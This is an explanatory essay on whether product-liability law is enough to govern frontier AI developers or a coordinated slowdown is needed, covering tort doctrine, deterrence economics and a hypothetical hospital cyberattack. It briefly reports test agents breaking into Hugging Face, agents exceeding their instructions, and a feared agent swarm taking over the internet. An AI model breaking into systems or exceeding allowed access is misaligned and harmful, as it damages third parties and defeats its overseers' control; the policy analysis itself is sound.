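# Is existing product-liability law enough to govern frontier AI developers, or is a coordinated slowdown needed?

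## The dispute and the legal ideas it rests on

Frontier developers are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. No US federal statute requires them to get a model approved before releasing it. But a person or business harmed by a model can try to sue its developer under product-liability law, which also covers cars, drugs and toys. In September 2026, executives, officials and lawyers began to argue publicly over whether the threat of such lawsuits gives developers enough reason to be careful, or whether the leading companies also need to slow down together.

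### The exchange of 12 to 15 September 2026

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay on 12 September that asked companies and governments to slow the improvement of AI capabilities. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Elon Musk agreed the same day, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026).

David Sacks replied on Sunday. Sacks is a venture capitalist who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and was the White House's AI and crypto "czar" until earlier in the year. He told the two chief executives to "go ahead", since they run the companies at the frontier and can decide to slow it. He also gave them two selfish reasons to slow down, which Asianet Newsable quoted at length. He said they face "massive product-liability exposure" if a model enables a truly damaging cyberattack, and that customers already punish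 models that behave unpredictably. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, he thought trading some power for reliability was simply good business.

He offered nothing in return. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks refused to suspend antitrust law (the law against anticompetitive agreements between rivals) "so you can form a cartel". Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* (2026) quotes the statement that set the legal terms of the dispute: "Stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability." Sacks had opposed such a process for months. In June he argued that an "FDA for AI", modelled on the agency that approves drugs, could make America lose its lead over China, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’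 warns US could lose AI race to China*.

Sacks also conceded, in the same September post, that he does not see what the companies see in the lab. This matters because his scheme leaves the judgement of danger to the people who have seen the unreleased models, and relies on lawsuits and lost customers to keep those people honest.

President Trump rejected a slowdown on Monday on other grounds, writing that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president and that the government already has "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. Global News' *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a "hoax"* reported that in a later post he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. His administration had already used some of that power. In June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, and Anthropic cut off access for everyone because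 it couldn't check its users' citizenship, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats' Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), a partisan account.

In a post on Tuesday, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued that each developer already has the incentive and the ability to train its models at a safe pace on its own. He wrote that developers face "significant liability" for harm (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). He also expected customers to push developers toward safety, since people will not want agents that fail to do what they ask (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Mark Zuckerberg says market forces can keep AI safe*, 2026). As evidence, he cited Meta's decision to delay its Muse agent. Thomas, reporting for Reuters, noted that weeks earlier Meta had agreed to pay up to $18 billion, without admitting wrongdoing, to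 settle state lawsuits alleging that it designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. Either side of the dispute could cite the settlement, since lawsuits did reach one of the world's largest companies, but only after the alleged harm.

Jensen Huang, who heads Nvidia, the main supplier of chips for training AI models, spoke the same day at the software company Salesforce's Dreamforce conference. He called safety an engineering problem rather than a legal one, and said that no new laws are necessary because market forces already press companies to hold back products they do not trust. Infobae's *No necesitamos nuevas leyes ni nuevas regulaciones* (2026) gives the fullest account of the speech and notes that this position suits a company whose growth depends on selling ever more AI systems.

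Sacks and Zuckerberg rely on lawsuits and customers, Huang mainly on the market, and Trump mainly on the powers of his own office, although commentators tend to treat the four men as one camp. Evidence that lawsuits deter poorly would hurt Sacks's case much more than Trump's.

### Supporters of liability who want more than liability

*AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?*, The Indian Express' reprint of a New York Times news report, says an "unlikely coalition" now holds that AI companies are legally responsible when their systems go rogue. The coalition includes Huang, Sacks and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection and antitrust agency, under President Biden.

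The members mean different things by it. Khan wants officials to enforce existing laws before they listen to the executives' manifestos. She points out that people have already filed many suits against AI companies, that several judges have let such cases past the initial stage, and that executives can be personally liable. She also wants Congress to consider mandatory testing of advanced systems, independent supervision and the break-up of the largest AI companies. She opposes the antitrust exemption that Amodei requested.

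The New York Times editorial board takes a similar line in a piece that DT Next reprinted. It calls liability "an incomplete answer" with two great advantages: the laws are on the books, and they are powerful. The board would have Congress create a federal commission to license new models, with testing before release and investigations after accidents. It expects nothing of the kind soon, so it treats lawsuits as the best defence available in the meantime. (The Times has its own quarrel with the industry, a copyright suit against OpenAI and Microsoft.)

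Distrust of regulators also draws some people on the left towards the courts. Common Dreams' *If the AI Executives Are Driving Drunk, We Should Nail Them* grants that sensible regulation would be desirable but questions whether anyone wants Trump's appointees to run it. It argues that state prosecutors and private claimants can act whoever is in the White House. Josh Marshall, who edits Talking Points Memo and intensely dislikes Sacks, concedes that Sacks has identified a key issue. In Marshall's view, large technology companies have a history of creating externalities, costs that a business imposes on others and does not pay for, and liability is a way to make the companies pay.

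The public seems to agree with the principle. The Argument's *We need to be able to sue AI companies* reports that 79% of American voters in the magazine's poll said companies should definitely or probably be liable when people follow a chatbot's advice and come to harm. The question was about advice, so the result is little evidence of what voters think should happen when an agent breaks into a hospital's computers, and no evidence of whether they think lawsuits are enough.

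Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, thinks the dispute wrongly treats liability and regulation as alternatives. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) agrees that companies should pay for the damage they cause, but denies that this is a reason not to regulate them. He writes that commercial aviation has both liability and regulation, and needs both. He quotes Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, who says governments apply standards, verification, incident reporting and liability to cars, planes, drugs and finance.

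### Three claims to test

Most of these positions rest on one of three claims.

- Liability alone is enough. Existing law, together with pressure from customers, already makes developers about as careful as they should be. Sacks and Zuckerberg hold this view, and Huang comes close to it.
- Liability with disclosure and audits is enough. Courts and customers can react only to what they can find out, so developers must also publish their safety plans, report incidents and admit outside auditors. Kornbluh's list points this way.
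- Neither is enough without a slowdown. Capabilities are improving too fast for lawsuits or auditors to keep up, so several developers must limit their pace. Amodei and Altman hold this view.

Khan and the Times editorial board fit the list imperfectly because both want more than disclosure, but neither makes a slowdown central. A regulator that can refuse a licence can also delay a release, however, so how much licensing differs from a slowdown depends on how often the regulator refuses.

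Much of the disagreement comes from different estimates of the danger. Sacks told CBS News that the alarm "is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Nothing on that scale has happened. Ordinary lawsuits will seem too weak to someone who believes his forecast but sufficient to someone who shares Sacks's view.

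The word "slowdown" also covers several arrangements. Sacks and Zuckerberg are content with a unilateral pause, a delay that one developer imposes on itself. A coordinated slowdown binds several developers, either by agreement or by order. In a voluntary industry slowdown, the companies set the pace among themselves, and their agreement binds only those who join. Competitors who jointly hold back their products may break antitrust law, so Amodei asked for permission first. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, answered that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new rules.

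A government can order a slowdown without the companies' agreement, but it needs legal authority and officials able to judge when to use it. Abdul El-Sayed, whom Michigan elected to the Senate in November 2026, campaigned for a federal agency with the power to block releases and order a pause. Sacks objects to such powers for more than the delay they would cause. On a podcast that month, he predicted that an agency able to withhold approval would use that power to make models suppress speech officials dislike, as he believes the government pressured social media companies to do during the pandemic. Democrats, who had just won control of Congress, planned both rules on when AI companies are liable and independent testing of leading models, the kind of approval Sacks fears.

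Danielle Citron, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues in *Responsabilidad objetiva para los ejecutivos del sector de la IA* that sufficiently strict liability might itself make developers slow down while they work out how to operate safely, or change course where they cannot. She would thus rely on the courts for the slowdown that Amodei seeks by agreement, but the liability she has in mind is harsher than the kind Sacks invokes.

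### Tort law and a car with faulty brakes

Tort law lets someone who suffers harm seek compensation by suing the person or company responsible. The injured party, rather than a prosecutor as in criminal law, brings the case and usually has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. In the United States, most tort law is state law, so the details vary by state.

Suppose a car's brakes fail on a long hill and the car hits a wall. The driver might sue the manufacturer for negligence, which is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The driver would have to show that a careful manufacturer would have done something this one did not, such as testing the brakes on long descents, and that the omission led to the crash. The Times editorial board explains that a company is generally liable for negligence if it knew or should have known of the danger. A manufacturer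 that took every sensible precaution is not liable for negligence, even though the brakes failed.

Strict liability is liability for harm whether or not the defendant was careless. Product liability, the part of tort law that holds makers and sellers responsible for defective products, is partly strict, because an injured driver can win without proving carelessness but must still prove that the car was defective. Courts recognise three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a fault in one item, as when a single car leaves the factory with a cracked brake line. A design defect affects the whole product line, as when every car of a model has brakes that overheat on hills, although a better design was available at reasonable cost. A warning defect is a failure to warn the buyer of a danger, for example that the brakes weaken when the car tows a trailer.

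Copies of an AI model are identical, so a claimant will rarely find a defect in just one copy, like a cracked brake line in one car, and will usually have to attack the design or the warnings. Strict liability is less strict for these claims than its name suggests. In many states, courts judge a design by whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk, which is close to asking whether the maker was careful. *A Well Traveled Path Forward for AI Products* also starts from cars and arrives at the same test for AI. The test is whether the company could have foreseen the harm and reduced the risk by a reasonable design, warning or safeguard, and whether its failure to do so contributed to the harm.

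The harsher form of strict liability applies to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, which remain dangerous even when done carefully. The claimant need not prove any defect. The Times editorial board compares this to owning a tiger. If the tiger bites a neighbour, the owner pays, however well trained or guarded the tiger was. Citing the law professor Bryan Choi, the board adds that lawmakers imposed this standard on early aviation.

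Sacks and the board are therefore recommending different laws under the same name. A developer might well defeat the kind of design-defect claim Sacks has in mind by showing that no reasonable alternative design existed, but under the tiger rule it would pay anyway. The board proposes that state legislatures add this rule, so relying on it means going beyond existing law. The European Union has chosen to extend product liability to standalone software, which it treats as a product under strict liability from 9 December 2026, as Constantin reports. This should make claims over defective commercial AI software easier to bring, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026).

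If the driver wins, the manufacturer pays compensatory damages, which cover losses such as the hospital bill, missed wages, the wrecked car and pain. A court may add punitive damages if the conduct was especially bad, for example if executives knew that the brakes failed and sold the car anyway. Punitive damages go beyond the loss to punish the company and discourage others.

The manufacturer pays these damages only after a crash. Safety standards, by contrast, govern the brakes before anyone buys the car, and recall duties require the manufacturer to repair a known fault before it hurts more people. With a remedy after the event, no official has to know in advance which design is safe. The company that knows the product best chooses the design and pays if it chose badly. The drawback is that someone has to be hurt first and then wait for compensation. When Senator Josh Hawley asked in 2023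 why Congress should not simply let people sue AI companies, Marcus answered that lawsuits would be too slow for many of the problems that concerned him. Hawley asked whether they would be slower than Congress. Marcus said that in some ways they would, and added that litigation can take a decade or more.

Courts can also sometimes act before harm occurs. At the end of September, Florida's attorney general asked a state court to temporarily block OpenAI from developing new models unless an outside group had approved its safety measures. If the court agreed, the lawsuit would partly serve as an approval process.

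Sacks fears that a federal approval process would supersede product liability, but whether it did would depend on how Congress wrote the statute. Federal law can displace state law, which lawyers call preemption, and Supreme Court rulings on federal approval have gone both ways. In 2008 the Court held that approval of the riskiest medical devices bars most state-law claims about their safety. A year later it held that approval of a drug's label does not bar a claim over inadequate warnings. Sacks's objection is therefore fair if Congress follows the medical-device model, but weak if it follows the drug model. The single federal rulebook for AI that he backed in June, in place of rules that differ from state to state, carries a similar risk. Product liability is mostly state law, so a rulebook with a broad enough preemption clause would remove the lawsuits on which his argument depends.

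## How the prospect of damages is supposed to make a developer careful

Sacks wants to keep those lawsuits because he expects them to change what a developer does before anyone gets hurt, an effect economists call deterrence. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to spend money preventing it, up to the point where prevention costs more than the harm would. Deterrence doesn't require goodwill, but it works only if the company expects to pay roughly what the harm costs.

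### A sunken barge and a delayed model

The best-known statement of the idea comes from a dispute about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke loose from a pier in New York Harbor after a tug's crew had adjusted its lines. It drifted against a tanker, and the tanker's propeller broke a hole in the barge, which sank. Nearby tugs with pumps could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because the barge's attendant had left 21 hours earlier. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, Judge Learned Hand (1947) had to decide whether the owner had been careless.

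He reasoned that the owner's duty depends on three quantities: the probability P that the barge breaks away, the loss L if she does, and the burden B of adequate precautions. An owner who skips a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L.

Hand put no numbers into his formula. He held only that the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during working hours in a crowded wartime harbour, and he left the owner to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

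The same comparison works for the release of a model. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer's new model has a 5% chance of causing $2 billion of harm to other people. Another month of testing would cut the chance to 2% and cost the company $40 million. The expected harm, which is the probability multiplied by the loss, falls from $100 million to $40 million, so the month prevents $60 million of expected harm. A company that must pay for all the harm it causes will wait, since waiting is cheaper. (P has to mean the three percentage points that the delay removes, because the remaining 2% is there whether the company waits or not.)

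Now suppose the company expects to pay only half the time, because some victims will never trace the harm to it or will fail to prove their case. Waiting then saves it $30 million but still costs $40 million, so it releases the model at once, even though the danger to everyone else is unchanged. With these figures, the company won't wait if its chance of having to pay is below two-thirds.

That calculation assumes that the company pays for harm whether or not it was careful. Negligence can give a stronger incentive. If a court would treat the extra month as reasonable care, a company that waits owes nothing even if the harm still happens, so waiting removes all of its expected liability. That liability is $100 million if courts always make a careless company pay and $50 million if they do so half the time. Both exceed the $40 million cost of waiting, so the company waits. But the court has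 to know the risks and costs well enough to decide that reasonable care required the extra month. A judge could draw on long experience of harbours, but nobody has a comparable record for a new AI model. If the company thinks a court will accept two weeks of testing, it will probably test for two weeks.

Liability also leaves the company to act on its own estimate of the danger. If its executives believe that the month's delay would cut the risk from 1% to 0.4%, they expect it to save only $12 million, and they won't wait even if they are certain to be held liable for any harm. Damages make a company take other people's losses as seriously as its own, but they do little to correct sincere overconfidence before the first large judgment.

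### How carefully, and how much

Hand's formula tests how carefully someone does something. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the economist Steven Shavell distinguished this level of care from the activity level, which is how much of it they do. For example, people who drive with due care still hit some pedestrians. Under negligence they don't pay for those accidents, so they consider only their own enjoyment when deciding whether to go for a drive, and they drive too much. Under strict liability they pay for every accident they cause, so they drive only when a trip is worth more to them than the harm they should expect it to do.

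The same thing happens in a business through prices. Under negligence, careful taxi drivers aren't liable for injuries to pedestrians, so their fares leave out the cost of those injuries and passengers take too many rides. Strict liability raises fares by the expected cost of the injuries, so passengers take fewer rides.

For a developer, the activity is building and releasing models. In the example above, the model still has a 2% chance of causing $2 billion in harm after the extra month of testing, which is an expected harm of $40 million. Suppose releasing it would earn the company $30 million after the cost of the delay. Under negligence, the company has taken due care and owes nothing, so it releases the model even though the expected harm to others exceeds its profit. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay $40 million, so it would withhold the model or look for a way to make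 it safer.

A court in a negligence case can ask whether a developer should have tested a particular model for longer. It is much less likely to ask whether the developer should have trained a more capable model at all, or released four in a year instead of two. A bold court could examine a company's pace, since care is in practice whatever precautions courts are willing to examine. But it would then have to weigh the benefits of a whole research programme against its dangers, which is an unusual task for a jury. Existing claims over defective design mostly work like negligence, so even if every victim sues and every judge gets the case right, developers largely don't pay for the risks created by the overall pace of AI development, which is what worries Amodei.

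Strict liability would make developers pay for the harm they cause. This would apply to every developer within the courts' reach, so the companies could all slow down without an agreement and without the antitrust exemption that Sacks refuses them. This reasoning explains Citron's proposal. But liability sets no limit on development, so a company that values being first at more than its expected damages will pay them and carry on.

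Shavell's result also depends on some assumptions that fit AI imperfectly. He treats the market as competitive and leaves out the cost of running the courts and any benefits the seller can't charge for. If a model helps researchers find a drug, most of the gain goes to patients, and a developer that pays for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit may supply too little. A hospital also has less reason to patch its computers if somebody else will pay for a break-in. Courts can deal with that by reducing or refusing damages for careless victims, but Shavell proved that no rule based on the two sides' care and the harm done can make both choose the right level of activity. Strict liability is the better choice when the injurer's activity matters more than the victim's. That seems to be the case when a swarm of agents attacks hospitals, since hospitals can hardly stop using computers.

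American courts may be reluctant to hold AI developers strictly liable. They generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, a restriction that Shavell (2018) considers an error in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*. Whether AI development counts as uncommon depends on whether a court focuses on training frontier models, which only a few companies do, or on using them, which hundreds of millions of people do.

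### Liability or rules made in advance

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), Shavell also asks when a society should rely on damages and when it should regulate directly. He argues that the answer depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Sacks's case is strongest on knowledge, because developers know far more than regulators about how their unreleased models behave. But they may know less than intelligence agencies about who is likely to misuse those models, and some of the dangers are so new that neither developers nor the government has measured them.

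The case for regulation is stronger when the harm is very large or hard to trace, because the developer may be unable to pay for it or may escape suit. A large developer could pay for the $2 billion accident in the example, but the internet-wide attack that Amodei fears would cost many times more, and damages that a company cannot pay do not deter it.

Liability can be cheaper to run than regulation, because courts have nothing to do until someone is hurt, while a regulator has to inspect careful and careless companies alike. But lawsuits are expensive. In US product cases, victims and companies together spend more than a dollar on legal costs for every dollar that reaches a victim, according to *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010). Frontier AI is unusual in that a handful of developers could harm a very large number of people, so inspecting five or ten companies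 may well be cheaper than trying a hundred thousand claims.

Shavell concluded that liability suits ordinary accidents, and that significant hazards to health or the environment call for direct regulation. By that standard, courts should mostly handle bad advice from a chatbot, and a regulator should mostly handle help with making a pathogen. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), assumes that a regulator knows too little to set the right standard and that some injurers escape suit or cannot pay. Under those assumptions, using both liability and regulation generally does better than using either alone. The model supports Marcus's complaint about a false choice between the two, but it doesn't address whether several companies should slow down together.

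### What customers can punish

Sacks and Zuckerberg also count on customers to make developers careful, and Zuckerberg is especially confident that they will. "Any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind," he wrote, according to Hindustan Times' *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom*. Alignment here means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people expect of it.

Customers sometimes punish a dangerous product faster than any court could. Polinsky and Shavell give several examples. Tylenol's share of the painkiller market fell from 35% to 5% in 1982 after seven people died from contaminated capsules. Odwalla's juice sales fell by 90% after an outbreak of *E. coli*. Audi's sales fell by 69% after reports that its cars accelerated by themselves, although a later government study blamed the drivers. Buyers also reward safety, which has long allowed Volvo to charge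 more for its cars. A business that gives an AI agent access to its accounts has at least as much reason to care about safety, so the argument from market pressure is strong for agents that disobey or harm their users.

Even for users, though, it works only if customers know how risky each seller is, a condition Shavell identified in 1980. If diners know only that restaurants in general sometimes cause food poisoning, a restaurant that cleans its kitchen can't charge more for its meals, because nobody can tell that it is cleaner. Careless restaurants then stay in business. Companies that buy AI agents are often in the same position. They have read that agents sometimes exceed their instructions, but they have few ways to compare different developers' agents on that point. Zuckerberg also asked for "a larger and more diverse ecosystem of evaluators". On Shavell's reasoning, his argument depends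 on the information such evaluators would provide, since customers can't discipline developers without it.

Polinsky and Shavell add that the market reacts weakly to harms that are rare, hard to trace to a product, slow to appear or concealed. Tylenol's market share also recovered to 24% by the end of the year, after its maker introduced tamper-resistant packaging and gave away many coupons.

The argument is much weaker for people who never bought the product. Fishermen whose waters an oil company pollutes can't punish it by buying elsewhere, and the company's customers may not care. For this reason Polinsky and Shavell, who doubt the value of making firms liable to their customers, think the case for liability to strangers is stronger. Misuse of AI fits this pattern. A criminal who uses a model to break into a hospital's computers has no reason to switch developers if the model does what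 he asks. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were being tested, so no customer was using them.

Sacks could fairly answer that a developer would still lose business after an attack of that kind, because ordinary customers would conclude that it can't control its agents. That is plausible for loss of control, where the same fault threatens users and outsiders. But the fear of losing customers gives a developer little reason to give up a profitable capability that works as intended and is dangerous when misused, or to be cautious with a model it uses only inside the company.

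### Aircraft, cars and vaccines

The evidence from other industries on whether liability makes companies more careful is less encouraging than Sacks's confidence suggests. Polinsky and Shavell reviewed it for widely sold products. The legal scholar George Priest had compared US accident statistics through the 1970s and 1980s, when product-liability suits multiplied, and found no visible effect on accident rates. But his figures covered accidents of every kind, so they could have hidden a small improvement in product safety.

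Studies of single industries reached similar conclusions. Makers of small aircraft spent $24 million on defending and paying claims in 1976 and $210 million in 1986. Fatal accidents had been declining for years and continued to decline, but more slowly. A later study concluded that liability had made flying more dangerous by depressing sales of new planes, so that people flew older ones. For cars, John Graham's statistical analysis of the years 1950 to 1988 found that liability had not measurably reduced deaths. He also examined five safety problems, including the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, and concluded that manufacturers responded mainly to regulators and to worries about their reputation. He found that liability was not necessary for any of the improvements, although it may have hastened some of them, partly because lawsuits attract publicity.

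Makers of the childhood vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus faced an average of two lawsuits a year from 1978 to 1980 and 217 a year from 1985 to 1987, but the vaccine's safety did not change. The makers may have ignored the threat, or they may have had nothing safer to sell.

These findings should lower confidence that damages alone make companies careful, but they don't transfer neatly to AI. Aircraft, cars and vaccines all had demanding federal regulators, and Polinsky and Shavell say that liability may add less in such industries than elsewhere. Frontier developers have no comparable regulator, so liability has more room to improve safety. Polinsky and Shavell also report good results from regulation, including an estimate that new car-safety rules saved as many as 9,200 lives. This evidence is a reason to want a regulator for AI, which Sacks opposes.

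In *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, the law professors Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) thought Polinsky and Shavell's evidence was "surprisingly scant" and their inference from it even weaker. They called the studies inconclusive and objected that the studies compare strict liability with negligence, which cannot show what would happen if makers faced no liability at all. They added that few bodies of law could prove their worth by the standard Polinsky and Shavell apply to product liability. They also objected that the article leaves out accountability, the principle that people wrongfully injured by a company should be able to make it answer for the injury. They seem right about both the evidence and the omission. But accountability is a reason to have lawsuits even if they deter nobody, so it can't support the claim that lawsuits will keep a developer careful.

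### Does liability chill innovation?

Opponents of heavy liability fear that it will stop useful products along with dangerous ones. Medical implants are the clearest example. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its devices failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and had far more money. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants followed, and large suppliers began to withdraw their materials from makers of all kinds of implants.

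Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation*, used this shock as a natural experiment. Using US medical-device patents applied for between 1985 and 1995, they compared implants, excluding jaw and breast implants, with other devices before and after the bankruptcy. Implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices. Both groups had followed similar trends before 1990, and the fall was significant even in comparison with foreign companies, which could get materials elsewhere more easily. They estimated the cost of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year at least, without subtracting any benefit from greater safety. Congress exempted the suppliers from most of this liability in 1998, and implant patenting recovered gradually after four or five years.

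Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where the same thing could happen. Like DuPont, a frontier developer sells one general-purpose input to many industries, some of them risky and full of small companies that would go bankrupt if sued. It might respond to liability by refusing to serve medical start-ups, for example. But patenting in polymers did not fall significantly, because implants were a tiny part of the suppliers' business. Liability of that kind could likewise take useful AI applications off the market while the most capable models went on improving as fast as before.

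Implants may also be an unusual case. Galasso and Luo cite two earlier large studies, one of them their own, that linked higher liability to more research spending or more patents. A company that fears lawsuits may fund research into safer designs.

Galasso and Luo's more recent paper, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024), looks at lawsuits against the makers themselves. It follows 45 leading medical-device companies from 1995 to 2020. Major sets of lawsuits lasted about seven years on average, and while one was under way, the companies being sued were about 40% less likely to apply to bring out a new product in the same category. Competitors in that category also slowed down, but by less. The effect did not spread to other categories and ended soon after the litigation did. Devices that came out during and after the lawsuits were safer than earlier ones.

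This is the best evidence that Sacks's side could cite, since it shows lawsuits slowing the release of a suspect kind of product and improving what follows. But it comes from an industry that already had a regulator, and the slowdown began only after people had been hurt. The lawsuits may also have delayed some improvements, because lawyers advise companies to be wary of redesigning a product during litigation, in case the change looks like an admission of a defect. The companies kept inventing, and their patenting did not slow, but they held back what they sold. Holding back sales protects the public when the danger comes from products on the market, but it would do less about models that can cause harm while a developer is still testing them, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

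## What a claimant must prove against an AI developer

Damages deter a developer only if the people its models harm can win them in court. In *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 RAND guide for developers and policymakers, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey concluded that tort law already exposes careless developers to substantial liability. They also concluded that nobody can be sure how courts will apply it, particularly when someone misuses a model. Much of that uncertainty remains. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, approved a project on AI liability in October 2024, and Ramakrishnan is working on it. Many courts follow the institute's summaries of tort law.

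A hypothetical case shows the difficulties. A criminal buys access to a frontier model and uses it to shut down a hospital's computers for three days. A patient dies from an allergic reaction to a drug because her doctors cannot check her allergies. The hospital spends $2 million rebuilding its systems and loses $10 million in income. A pharmacy across the street, which depends on the hospital's visitors, loses $50,000. The patient's family, the hospital and the pharmacy all want the developer to pay.

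### Is a model a product?

Strict product liability applies only to products, not services. The Institute's 1998 summary of the law defines a product as a tangible item distributed commercially, and includes other things, such as electricity, if people buy and use them in much the same way. A customer who pays for access to a frontier model usually doesn't get a copy of it. The model runs on computers the developer controls and returns answers over the internet, which looks more like a service.

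A law scholar writing in Lawfare argues that neither tangibility nor the distinction between products and services suits AI, and would treat models like drugs, with official review before release and lawsuits afterwards. Some judges have already moved toward treating AI as a product. In Garcia v. Character.AI, the court accepted that a chatbot app could be a product for claims about its design rather than its expressive content, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. That ruling decided whether the case could proceed, and judges in other states are free to disagree.

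A claimant who loses this argument can still sue for negligence, which also covers services. Losing may make little practical difference, because courts judge most product designs by a test close to negligence.

### What counts as a defect in a trained model

States use two main tests for a defective design, and some use both. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. The risk-utility test compares the product with a reasonable alternative design, taking into account what that design would cost.

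The consumer-expectations test works well when anyone can see that something went wrong, as when an agent asked to sort a user's email empties his bank account. It is little help to the hospital, because ordinary people have no settled view of how well a model should resist a criminal who keeps rephrasing a request. California's highest court decided in 1994 that juries should not use the test for technical questions beyond everyday experience. The test can also reward bad behaviour, since users who have read about misbehaving agents may expect less of them.

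The hospital would therefore probably have to propose an alternative design. In a case about a car, an engineer can point to a stronger bracket and estimate its cost. A model's behaviour emerges from its data and training rather than being designed part by part, and retraining the model to remove one fault can change how it behaves elsewhere. An expert could still suggest changes such as removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model further to refuse certain requests, checking users' identities, or running a separate program to screen requests and answers.

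The screening program is the easiest of these to prove, because an expert can test the same model with and without it. Suppose, using invented figures, that it would have stopped 80 of every 100 attempts to use the model for break-ins but also blocked 2% of legitimate requests from security engineers. A jury would have to decide whether the protection was worth the inconvenience. If a rival's model of similar ability was already refusing to help with break-ins, the developer could hardly claim that a safer design was impossible.

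The developer's own improvements after the attack are less useful as evidence. Federal courts generally do not let a claimant use a later safety measure to prove that the earlier product was defective, although they allow it as evidence that the measure was feasible if the developer denies this. The rule encourages companies to fix their products. But developers replace their models every few months, so much of the evidence that a safer model was possible will come from models released after the harm.

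Once a US judge lets a case proceed, the claimant can demand the AI developer's internal documents and question its employees under oath. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for tighter control of AI and has drafted a model strict-liability bill, therefore overstates the difficulty when it calls proving a defect "an impossible burden" if the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory. Courts can sometimes do without internal evidence, according to Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University. She told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that fact alone.

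Her example fits an agent that does something plainly wrong. It fits the hospital's case less well, because the criminal may have asked for help with a series of ordinary programming tasks, each harmless on its own. The hospital would need experts to explain why the model should have detected the pattern. That evidence is too expensive for a pharmacy that has lost $50,000, though a hospital seeking $12 million can afford it.

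### Warnings

A developer must also warn users of dangers it knew about or should have foreseen, unless those dangers are obvious. Frontier developers publish long reports on the risks of new models, which help them respond to users who say they weren't warned. The reports also help claimants, because a developer that has described a danger in print can't easily argue later that the danger was unforeseeable.

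Warnings matter most when the injured person is the user, such as someone who follows a chatbot's medical advice. Many states also require a company to warn customers about serious dangers it discovers after the sale. This duty fits AI well, since developers can watch how people use their models and often learn of a new failure within weeks. But no warning would have saved the patient in the hospital, because she never used the model and the criminal would have ignored it.

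### When a criminal comes between the developer and the victim

The claimants must show that the attack would not have happened, or would have done less damage, without the model. The developer will reply that the criminal could have used a competitor's model, or an open-weight model run on his own machine. Investigators may not know which model he used, since he had no reason to keep records and may have used several.

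Courts have occasionally relaxed this requirement. In 1980 California's highest court allowed women harmed by DES, a drug their mothers had taken in pregnancy, to recover damages from its makers in proportion to each maker's market share, because nobody could tell whose pills a particular mother had taken. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, includes market-share liability among the existing doctrines that courts might apply to AI. But the DES makers had all sold the same drug, while AI models differ in what they can do and how readily they refuse requests. Dividing damages by market share would therefore make careful developers pay for harm caused by careless ones.

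Even if the claimants can identify the model, they must show that the law should hold its developer responsible for what a criminal chose to do. Courts used to excuse a defendant almost automatically when someone else's deliberate crime caused the harm. Today most courts hold a defendant responsible if the crime was one of the dangers that made its conduct careless, but they apply this rule unevenly. In 1998 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit against the makers of the fertiliser that Timothy McVeigh allegedly used to bomb a government building in Oklahoma City. In 2003 a federal judge in New York let victims of the September 11 attacks sue Boeing for designing cockpit doors that hijackers could force open.

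A developer will compare its model to fertiliser, which millions use properly and very few use to kill. The hospital will compare it to the cockpit door, because developers test for this kind of misuse and build safeguards against it. The hospital's comparison seems stronger when a known safeguard was missing or easy to defeat, and weaker when an unusually skilled criminal got past good safeguards.

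### Losses that involve only money

If the claimants prove a defect and show that the criminal's act does not relieve the developer of liability, the family can recover for the patient's death, but the pharmacy will probably get nothing. Under the economic-loss rule, tort law generally compensates people for injuries and damaged property but not for financial loss alone. Judges worry that without a limit, one accident could produce claims from everyone who lost a sale. After a wall collapsed in midtown Manhattan in 1997 and the city closed the surrounding streets, New York's highest court refused to let nearby businesses recover for lost trade.

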